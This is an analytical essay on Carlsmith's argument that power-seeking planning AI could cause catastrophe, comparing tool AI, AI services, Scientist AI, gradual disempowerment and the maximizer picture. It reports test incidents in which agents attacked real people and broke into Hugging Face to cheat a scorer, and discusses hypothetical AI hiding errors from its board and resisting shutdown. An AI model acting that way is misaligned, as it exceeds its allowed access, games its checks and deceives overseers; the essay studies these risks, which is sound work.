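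The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It found that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Some actions targeted real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents contacted people with malicious files and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI called one sequence by Mythos 5 its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

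Trying to gain a foothold on other people's computers is power-seeking, and AISI had not authorized it. But AISI writes in its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real. It adds that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI ran the challenge with seven models, and the behavior was concentrated in one, Mythos 5. If the setup alone had caused the behavior, more of the models should have shown it, though Mythos 5 may simply have been more capable of attempting such actions.

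None of these incidents came close to the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures. OpenAI says that agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and credentials to its systems, and that the events didn't affect OpenAI's customer data. The premise counts combined damage, so small incidents add to the total, but reaching the threshold would take an enormous number of them. These agents were also in tests with reduced safeguards, not in ordinary deployment.

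### Early confirmation or overreach on a task?

One of METR's three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this reading, the incident confirms the core of Carlsmith's argument. Capable planners pursued an objective their designers didn't want, recognized that access and credentials would help, and sought both without being told to. After one agent found a way in, hundreds joined within hours, and more than 90 percent of those already active on the message board took part.

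The other reading is that the agents badly overreached on a task but made no strategic bid for power. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison suits a system that fulfills a request in a way the requester would never have accepted. An agent seeking lasting control would have seen OpenAI's staff as the main obstacle, but these agents focused on the scorer. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to abandon Hugging Face as a target once the attack produced nothing useful for cheating, although METR notes that it may just have run out of time.

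The second reading seems to describe the agents' motives better, but it gives limited reassurance. Carlsmith's inference never required a system to want power for its own sake. A passing score on a hacking test is a very narrow objective, yet it was enough to motivate a multi-day attack on another company. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extraordinary amount of reasoning effort, and that as agents used more, some turned to riskier strategies. These agents could run for days, so power that took days to acquire was still useful to them. If the same is true of agents that work for months, narrow objectives could motivate much larger grabs for power.

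On the other hand, the agents' narrow focus made them easier to stop. As far as METR could tell from the period it examined, they didn't hide copies of themselves for later or try to keep OpenAI from ending their runs. To disempower people, AI systems would have to keep the power they gain when people try to take it back, and the evidence for that behavior comes mostly from artificial experiments such as Anthropic's.

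A more direct test would check whether an agent gives up access it no longer needs for the task. The Hugging Face incident couldn't provide this test because OpenAI's setup shut down each agent after it submitted an answer. In AISI's tests, agents left behind accounts that others could reuse, but the evidence doesn't show whether they left the accounts open on purpose or forgot to close them, as people also do.

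## Whether useful AI, or catastrophe, requires a planning agent

OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face because OpenAI had built them to work on a task over many steps and let them run for days. A system that only answered questions about software flaws could not have started such an attack. If people can get what they want from AI without planning agents, they have little reason to build APS systems, and Carlsmith's premise about incentives is false. If AI can disempower humanity without planning, the definition of APS systems leaves out part of the danger.

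### Why anyone would build a planner

Carlsmith assumes that people have strong incentives to automate powerful skills, but he doesn't assume that this requires APS systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to involve planning, at least at the level of performance he saw in 2021. Developers might also choose other designs because they fear APS systems, or for ethical reasons, since planning and strategic awareness may be among the properties that make a system matter morally for its own sake. He accepts that APS systems may never become very important. If they do, he expects people to use them alongside many other kinds of AI.

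He still gives three reasons to expect developers to build them, the most important being that they are useful. Planning is a powerful, general way to get results in complicated, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error, such as a product launch or an expensive laboratory experiment. Strategic awareness helps too, because a system that advises a company or a political campaign has to recognize who could block its plans and what would change their minds.

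Available techniques may also favor planning agents. Some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, offer too little data for an AI to learn them directly. The most efficient approach may be to train a general agent that understands how the world works, then adapt it to each task. General systems are also convenient. People carry a phone although a separate camera and flashlight would each work better, and one assistant who handles email, travel and scheduling is less trouble than three who have to coordinate.

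Finally, a system trained to predict text could learn to plan internally as a byproduct, and its designers might be unable to tell. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a minor example, since it can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want AI to do. Some concern would remain, because his other two reasons could still hold.

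Carlsmith is also wary of his own argument from usefulness. People often plan when they do a task, but he thinks this has been a poor guide to whether AI systems must plan to do it too. The same reasoning would suggest that a squirrel burying nuts is thinking about winter. By 2021, AI systems could write complex code and play StarCraft without clearly using high-level planning, and drive cars without clearly having a broad understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected the tasks to require these abilities.

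### Tools that display their results

A well-known proposal for doing without agents predates the APS definition. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

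On his account, an agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one. If the driver dislikes it, she can change the settings and get another, and the program has no reason to trick her into accepting the first.

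Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent locked in a box, which would have reasons to get out. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one. Wherever programmers can separate scoring an action from executing it, they can leave out the execution.

A tool of this kind might contain a lot of information about power without being an APS system. It is safe because it doesn't choose its output for the effect the output will have. Restricting a system to words would not be enough, since Carlsmith counts a system that only answers questions as a planner if it picks its answers to serve its objectives.

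Keeping a system from doing this may be difficult. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways a question-answering system could go wrong, such as manipulating its users into asking easier questions or changing the world to make it easier to predict. If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts of share prices, and traders act on those forecasts, the system could score well by causing a crash through its own announcement of one. Developers can avoid this particular incentive by training the system only on past prices, but then it can't learn from its own successes and failures.

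Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated forecaster might also make better predictions if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Karnofsky's answer on data gathering was that a tool treats its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, recommends what people should collect and why. Developers can drop human review for the kinds of request that experience has shown to be safe.

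That procedure is sensible, but it also shows how a tool can gradually become an agent. A programmer might at first approve every change that a coding assistant proposes. After a thousand good changes, she might let it edit files without asking, then run its own tests, and eventually release the software. Each step is convenient, and together they take the assistant from displaying proposals to executing them, though she never decided to build an agent.

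Many customers would also rather have a system act for them than show them what to do. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who observes that Google Maps users want to reach their destination without driving more than they want good directions. Karnofsky considered a related argument, that developers would choose agents to gain power and outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the Singularity Institute's theories about making agents friendly, and that the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good objection to the institute's research, but it doesn't reduce developers' incentive to build agents.

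### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every skill. People will also want new services, but AI systems can develop those too. In his view, such systems could together eventually match or exceed the abilities of a general superintelligence, without anyone having to build a general agent that improves itself. He calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" and concludes that self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value".

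He considers the worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that biomedical research consists of many jobs, including running experiments, modeling cells, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients. Different systems could automate each of these, so no system would have the job of curing cancer by whatever means worked. People could supervise the clinical trials and funding decisions, as law and institutional rules already require.

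Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make a system less dangerous. Optimizing a race car makes it useless for carrying a busload of passengers. Similarly, he argues, optimizing an AI system for a limited task while penalizing its use of computing power will remove abilities the task doesn't need and leave no spare computing time for planning world domination.

The intrusion into Hugging Face is a difficult case for Drexler's argument. Each of OpenAI's agents had the limited task of retrieving one string, yet hundreds of them spent days attacking another company. But his argument applies only if the task is limited in time and scope and the scoring penalizes wasted resources and unintended effects on people. OpenAI's training had instead reinforced probing for hidden files. The incident therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows that a narrow task is not enough to keep a system's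 methods narrow.

Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions for themselves. Computers have to react within fractions of a second to intercept a missile or trade at high frequency, but choosing a strategy is rarely so urgent. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for an immediate counterattack. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, he argues, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct.

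Carlsmith is less confident, because he thinks slow human decision-makers will increasingly hold back automated systems. Both could be right about different decisions. A head of state who chooses among a few strategies each month will hardly slow anything down, but a manager who has to approve every price change in an online store will. Drexler also concedes that competition may favor advisers who give appealing suggestions over those who give good ones, in which case a leader could keep her formal authority but lose much of her influence.

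Carlsmith and Drexler disagree less about APS systems than they seem to. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and the APS definition requires neither. Drexler's services also include stable agents that focus on one task. For example, a company might sell a service that plans and carries out an attack on a client's network, reports the flaws it found and then stops. This service would fit Drexler's model and could also be an APS system. Drexler could therefore be right that nobody needs a general self-modifying agent, even if there are strong incentives to build APS systems.

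Drexler thinks people will probably go beyond services and build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because many researchers want to and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes that by then, people will have other highly capable systems to help them manage the agents. Carlsmith agrees that systems outside the APS definition could help in this way, but adds that a heavily automated economy would also give a misaligned system more machinery to use.

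### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Both proposals predate the agents that companies now sell. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) responds to the industry's push toward agents by proposing a non-agentic alternative called "Scientist AI". It would be built to explain what it observes, whereas current systems learn to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so that the system did not become overconfident in one theory when several fit.

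Such a system might have advanced capability in research and know how a coup works, but it would not use that knowledge to pursue any goal. It resembles Karnofsky's tool in this way. The main difference is that he could point to software that already worked like this, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to design a training method that keeps goals from developing. They need one because of the possible byproducts that Carlsmith describes. Nobody has yet built a system this way that is as capable as the best agents, so it is not known whether the method would work in one.

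Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to guard against agents that other people build. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This could help even if Scientist AI never replaced agents, but Scientist AI would then be part of a larger system that does plan.

### The automated chief executive

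Carlsmith's imaginary chief executive is a system of this kind. None of its four programs is trying to increase earnings. The one that forecasts earnings would predict a loss as readily as a profit, and the one that generates plans never acts on them.

When the programs are connected, however, they choose actions by their predicted outcomes. If a new tax made a planned factory unprofitable, the earnings program would lower its estimate and the company would build something else. An observer who treated the whole system as a planner pursuing legal profits would predict this correctly, without knowing how the programs divided the work. Carlsmith stresses that the agency here is intentional, because the designers assembled the programs to perform a planning function.

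Suppose the board is considering replacing the system with one that the earnings program predicts will be less profitable. A plan to hide the current system's mistakes from the board would raise predicted earnings. The system would favor this plan unless the program that predicts human judges' approval predicted that they would disapprove.

Much therefore depends on that program, and a search for profit will tend to find its errors. Suppose the 20 most profitable plans are all ones the judges would reject, because breaking the rules pays. If the program wrongly clears 2 percent of such plans, and its errors are independent, the probability that it clears at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If it does, the system will choose a forbidden plan. If a more thorough search finds 100 forbidden plans that are more profitable than any permitted one, the probability rises to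 about 87 percent. Improving the search therefore makes the system more dangerous even when the program's accuracy stays the same.

Drexler rejects the assumption that a collection of AI systems must behave like one agent. Services can compete or criticize each other's proposals, and a client can consult one without the other. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can't negotiate with other programs or adapt to their goals, so he thinks developers can readily prevent collusion. He is right that a collection need not be an agent. A translation service, a route planner and an accounting program that serve the same customer have no common objective. But the chief executive's programs do have one, because their designers connected them to raise earnings. Competition between the parts doesn't prevent a collection from behaving like an agent. Departments in a company compete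 for money, but outsiders can still often predict what the company will do by assuming that it wants a profit.

In the chief executive example, modularity moves agency from the individual programs to the connections between them. This lets people read the plans that pass between the programs, test each program separately and replace a faulty one. People can also do some of the work themselves, for example by having real judges review the plans. But a judge who has to review 5,000 plans in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each. The company would then be under pressure to let the program that predicts the judges' verdicts decide alone, which would remove the main benefit of modularity.

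### What developers have built since

By 2026, the leading AI companies were building agents as well as tools. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

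Customers want such systems too. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37 percent.

These figures show that companies have strong incentives to build and use agents, since they are already paying to do so. They don't show that agents are *uniquely* useful, and Carlsmith's comfort depended on that question. Nobody has spent comparable sums testing how much of the same work a system like Scientist AI could do if people carried out its suggestions. Given the flat earnings figure, it is also unclear how much firms are buying agents because they help and how much because competitors are buying them.

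The figures are even weaker evidence of strategic awareness. An "agent" that a firm uses to process invoices may follow a fixed sequence of steps without any understanding of power. A long time horizon is better evidence of planning, because a task that takes a person two working days usually has steps that only make sense in light of later ones. But the task may be to repair a program, which doesn't require understanding what control over people would bring.

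Two of Carlsmith's reasons seem to have worked together. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text because that technique worked, and the models learned about power along with everything else. Developers then trained the models to carry out long tasks because finished work is more useful than advice. If so, models would still know about power even if developers gave up building agents. Anyone with access to a capable question-answering model could write a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

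### When people supply the plans

AI systems could also contribute to a catastrophe without doing the strategic planning themselves. For example, an intelligence agency could use an AI system that is superb at finding software flaws and writing convincing messages but does not plan beyond its current task. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and use each success to prepare the next. Stuxnet, the sophisticated worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, worked in roughly this way without advanced AI. It had no objectives of its own, and the people behind it did the planning.

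The AI does what the officers intend, so engineers have no misaligned behavior to correct, and a perfectly aligned system would serve the officers just as well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* similarly notes that people can misuse even a tool AI that is safe and securely confined. The outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if the agency's government used its advantage to take permanent control of the world. One could argue that the definition covers the officers and their system together, since the combination has all three APS properties, but the objectives would still belong to the officers.

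Carlsmith excludes such cases from his estimate, so they don't undermine his argument, but they are a reason not to treat his definition as a complete description of dangerous AI. Preventing them also requires different precautions, such as controlling who has access to the most capable systems. People are in some ways easier to stop than autonomous agents, because they have to communicate with one another, which leaves evidence, and can direct only so many operations at once.

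This danger demands less of the AI, which is a reason to expect it first, but that reason has become weaker for hacking. The models that defeated AISI's ranges planned their own attacks, so their hacking skill came with the ability to plan. A person who misused one would mainly choose whom to attack and why, and could leave the tactics to the model. Capability without planning is more plausible in specialized science, where a program that designs proteins might help a biologist make a weapon even though it doesn't plan.

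### Losing control without a takeover

Other accounts describe a catastrophe that nobody intends. In *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano (2019) describes two ways people could lose control. In one, training produces systems that seek influence, which is close to Carlsmith's concern. In the other, AI makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. A city might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, or investors might grow rich on paper while losing effective control over their resources. People correct the early failures with better measures, but the corrections stop working as the systems become harder to understand, and people gradually lose influence over where society is heading.

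The systems in the second story may well plan, but they don't have to make a bid for power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, those institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

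Carlsmith's general reply is that people would more easily notice, contain and correct dangers that don't involve power-seeking. This is convincing for a fault in one system, such as the electrical grid program that neglects a town, but harder to defend for a loss of control spread across a whole society.

Such a loss could be difficult to notice. Suppose that each year, people hand over to machines a tenth of the decisions they still make. After 20 years, they make only about 12 percent as many decisions as they did at the start, though no single year brought a dramatic change. Many of the changes would also be welcome. Drexler, whose proposed AI services are meant to avoid the dangers of agents, sees "enormous scope" for AI to please the people it harms. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot. Its developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to keep conversations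 going as long as possible, and users who enjoy those conversations are unlikely to report a fault.

The problem would be hard to contain because no particular machine is causing it. Every system might shut down when told to, as Carlsmith assumes, but a company that shut its systems down would lose business to one that didn't. Resistance would come from the people who profit from those systems or depend on them, rather than from the systems themselves. Climate change shows that a harm with no planning agent behind it can remain hard to correct for decades after people notice it.

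Other cases are more encouraging. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, even though companies were still making money from them. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, but an economy built around AI might have no affordable substitute for it. A slow process without an adversary would at least give people time to decide what to do, and no AI system would be falsifying the evidence in the meantime.

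The loss would be an existential catastrophe only if it were also permanent, and permanence is the hardest part of the gradual story to establish. If the machines don't resist, people could take back control whenever enough of them agreed to accept the consequences, unless something prevented this for good. People might depend on automated farms and hospitals so completely that switching them off would kill millions. Or a government with automated police might no longer need anyone's consent, though this again involves human rulers using obedient AI against other people.

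Gradual automation could also produce a planning agent. Carlsmith counts companies and nations as human agents because people are a central part of them. He notes that human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a fully nonhuman corporation. A company could become such a corporation by automating one job after another, until its board approved every plan without reading it. The company would then make plans, understand power and outperform its human competitors, even though nobody had set out to build an APS system. It might resist if a regulator tried to restrict it.

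## Comparison with the superintelligent maximizer

When Carlsmith wrote his report, the best-known picture of dangerous AI was the superintelligent maximizer, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain and maximizes a fixed utility function. He kept its central idea, that power is useful for almost any goal, and dropped most of the rest. To judge whether this was an improvement, we need to know why earlier writers expected a maximizer.

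### A chess robot and a paperclip factory

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its designers need not have given it any of these aims. It would resist being turned off, for example, because it cannot play chess while it is off. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

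He gave self-improvement a central role. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a system that improves its own algorithms will perform better from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to rewrite itself. If designers block access to its code, it will try to get around the barrier, perhaps by building a second system to run the modified program. But a careless rewrite could change its goal, and all its later actions would then serve the new one. It would therefore want to work out exactly what its goal is, represent it as a utility function and protect it.

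A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent usually can't be certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies each number by the outcome's probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the total:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest total.

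Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known example of a superintelligent maximizer. An AI system manages a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is far more capable than people, it converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can accompany almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't lead the system to a worthier goal. He also thought that a rapidly improving system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it take control of the world before anyone could catch up.

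Giving a maximizer a modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent extreme behavior. Bostrom also considered a system that only has to make a million paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least a million exist and 0 otherwise. After making them, it is 99.9 percent sure that it counted correctly. If a better counting machine would raise this to 99.99 percent, building one raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. The utility function includes nothing else, so the system has no reason to stop at that machine or the next one. A person given the same order would also plan, but would stop after counting the paperclips once or twice instead of going to extremes for a tiny gain.

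### Why capable agents were supposed to become maximizers

The main theoretical reason came from *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that an agent loses something by its own standards unless it acts like an expected-utility maximizer. In Omohundro's example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in New York and will pay $1 for each move to a city it prefers. It goes to Memphis, then Chicago, then back to New York, and is $3 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis.

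Inconsistent beliefs can also cost an agent money. An agent that assigns a 60 percent probability to rain and 60 percent to no rain might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and one worth $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and be certain to get back only $1.

Omohundro appealed to the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. As Omohundro presented it, any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. He noted that markets and evolution only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. But a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources, so it would approach perfect economic rationality.

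Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". In a passage quoted in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he wrote that violations of coherence "correspond to qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors". Behavior is dominated if the agent has an alternative that is at least as good in every case and better in some. This argument extends his account of consequentialist reasoning, in which an agent works backward from outcomes to actions. An agent that reasons well in this way should stop wasting resources and should look like a maximizer from the outside.

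*There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem establishes this. One difficulty is that an agent may have no preference between some options. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and an extra $100 from the Paris employer doesn't change that. No utility function can represent her preferences. If the jobs had equal utility, the $100 would make her prefer Paris, and if they had unequal utility, she would already have a preference. But nobody can exploit her as long as she doesn't trade the better Paris offer for Rome and then Rome for the original Paris offer.

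### Shah's objection

In a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah made the more basic objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the creature twitches exactly as it did, and 0 to every other history. The creature is then a perfect maximizer, though it isn't trying to achieve anything. The same method works for the agent that travels in circles, because a utility function over whole journeys can rank the round trip highest.

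*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument that maximizing some utility function doesn't imply goal-directed behavior, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. The commenter calls this technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The 2019 post that quotes Yudkowsky concludes that Shah is broadly correct, but that the issue is more complex than he suggests.

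One reply is that training would eliminate such odd preferences. If engineers score a delivery robot by the parcels it delivers, a robot that drives in circles scores badly, and training will favor one that chooses its routes as if it ranked outcomes consistently. This is a good reason to expect some trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on facts about training that the theorem doesn't cover. Coherence arguments are more useful when we already know that an agent cares about outcomes, because they then give it a reason to become more consistent.

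Carlsmith lists Shah's work among the objections he wanted to take into account. His definition avoids the problem because an agentic planner chooses actions by ranking their outcomes, which the twitching creature doesn't do. He treats whether people will build agentic planners as a separate question and addresses it with evidence about incentives and training.

### Ngo's forerunner

Carlsmith says his analysis is probably most similar to Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Ngo calls his central argument the "second species argument", after the comparison between humans and other apes. The argument is that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

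Ngo had already moved away from utility functions. He described agency through six traits that a system can have to different degrees: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Carlsmith's agentic planning combines planning and consequentialism. His strategic awareness is related to self-awareness, but it is more about understanding the effects of having power than about understanding the system's place in the world.

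Carlsmith's definition doesn't require scale or coherence. For Ngo, scale means sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods, and coherence means being unified behind a single plan. Ngo thought the usefulness of power leads to dangerous behavior only in agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from power and that pursue it even to extremes. Without these requirements, Carlsmith's definition covers more systems but gives less basis for predicting how far any of them will go.

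### What Carlsmith changed

The older picture varied between writers. Bostrom, for example, also discussed slower transitions and worlds with several superintelligent systems. The table compares the usual form of the older picture with Carlsmith's.

| | Superintelligent maximizer | APS systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Far beyond humans in nearly every domain | Better than the best humans at some set of tasks that grant power |
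| Objectives | A fixed utility function | Any criteria for ranking outcomes, which may change with circumstances |
| Time horizon | Usually unlimited | May be short |
| Understanding of power | Assumed to come with superintelligence | A separate condition |
| Number of systems | Usually one that takes control | Possibly many, whose effects add up |
| Takeoff (the rise in capability) | Usually very fast | No particular speed |
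| Self-improvement | Central | Not required |
| Usefulness of power | The main reason to expect conflict with humans | The same |

Lowering the required ability means the argument needs more premises. A system far beyond humans in every domain could presumably defeat them, so the older argument needed few steps to get from a bad goal to a catastrophe. A system that is superb only at hacking might do a lot of damage and still fail to defeat humanity. Carlsmith therefore needs separate premises about how much damage APS systems do and whether their power-seeking scales up to disempowering humanity.

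A slower takeoff with many systems also gives people time to learn. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that by default he expects years of work with systems that are "sufficiently APS" to provide real data about the problem. A single system that improved overnight would not give people that time, so proponents of the older picture had less need to explain why people would fail to correct their mistakes.

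Dropping self-improvement has a less obvious drawback. Omohundro argued that agents would become more consistent by examining and rewriting themselves. Carlsmith doesn't assume that an APS system can do this, so he can't use this argument to predict that a system that pursues its goals weakly will come to pursue them relentlessly.

Making strategic awareness a separate condition, by contrast, answers an objection. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program could never behave like Omohundro's robot, however much computing power it had, because its goal has meaning only within the space of moves and positions it searches, which doesn't include stealing a computer. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which lack strategic awareness just as AlphaGo does. The objection is much weaker against a system that plans with a model of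 the computers it runs on and the people who control them.

Carlsmith's account of objectives also fits modern training better. The older picture often suggested that programmers would write down a goal and leave out something important. Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile". If designers forgot boredom, for instance, the system's ideal future might be one wonderful moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that people make this kind of mistake when they list values from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs of faces rarely leave it out.

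Her comparison shows that a trained system can learn a complicated concept from examples, but it doesn't show that the system will care about that concept. Carlsmith describes a system that wanted only bananas, for example.

Recent agents look more like APS systems than maximizers. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model budget unspent even though their papers still had serious weaknesses. A system intent on writing the best possible paper would probably not have stopped there. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a narrow, temporary task, and they didn't need to be superintelligent or rewrite themselves first. Anyone relying on the older idea of a maximizer would have been watching for a much later kind of system.

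### Does weaker agency support the old conclusion?

Grace questions whether arguments about maximizers still work for weaker agents. She accepts that a utility maximizer could quickly become interested in controlling everything. Conflict can arise even between aims that seem compatible, such as making all things red and making all things cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each side has a reason to take it from the other.

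Real systems can't maximize perfectly, because the computation is intractable. Grace calls systems that push toward goals without being maximizers "pseudo-agents", a category that includes people. She imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, continues to a thermostat that also controls the windows, and near the far end includes a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

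A useful system might not be very far along this spectrum. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house in familiar conditions without looking for new ways to do so. It would have no tendency to make itself more coherent, because none of its rules would lead it to think about changing itself.

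Even an agent that tries to become coherent may not succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. Grace suspects that repairs usually go better than this, but she doesn't think we can take it for granted.

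She also doubts that customers want maximizers. If a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does terrible damage, a weaker one will probably cause smaller unpleasant surprises, and buyers will avoid it. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways.

The tidying robot isn't a problem for Carlsmith, because it doesn't plan and so isn't an APS system. A harder case is Grace's imagined AI system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It makes strategic plans and forecasts business conditions, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behavior. If it understands how gaining power would help Walmart and outperforms the best executives, it seems to meet all three conditions.

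The case shows that "close enough" to planning is vague. If an observer can predict the system's ordinary business decisions by treating it as a planner, we might count it as one, but then we can't assume that it would take an unusual opportunity to seize power. If the system must also be predictable in unusual situations, the systems that companies are buying may not qualify. Either reading is reasonable, but Carlsmith warned against switching from one to the other.

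Grace's argument is stronger against predictions of extreme behavior than against Carlsmith's scenario, in which many systems commit smaller abuses, such as bribing officials or misleading auditors, that could add up. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them.

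### Soares on planning and strategic awareness

Soares suspects that agentic planning is a much weaker condition than Carlsmith thinks. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he considers an AI system that designs proteins for tiny machines. A model trained to predict the position of every atom will mostly learn about atoms in the middle of large enzymes, whose positions don't affect whether the design works. To produce a working design, a system has to focus on the few facts that matter for the result. Soares would call this planning in pursuit of an objective, even if people build the protein themselves.

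Carlsmith is sympathetic, as long as the planning is the kind that supports predictions about power-seeking. He wonders whether a system could design such a machine in a "sphexish" way, a term that comes from the *Sphex* wasp, known for repeating a routine mechanically. He also imagines a system whose only aim is to produce, in a single pass, a design that a second system will rate as likely to work. Its designs would affect the world but would not have been optimized for taking it over. Soares answers that developers who could reliably give a dangerous system one short-term goal would already have solved the hard part of alignment.

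Grace and Soares therefore disagree about how much useful work weak planning can do. If hard engineering problems require the kind of planning that also gives a system reason to seek power, developers can't avoid the danger by building systems with weaker agency. When Grace and Soares wrote, nobody had built a system that could design such machines, so neither had direct evidence.

Soares puts less weight on strategic awareness. He expects the systems most likely to kill people to have it, but thinks a system used to end the danger is about equally likely to have it or lack it. Carlsmith replies that these are different questions, because a system could help end the danger without being one worth worrying about.

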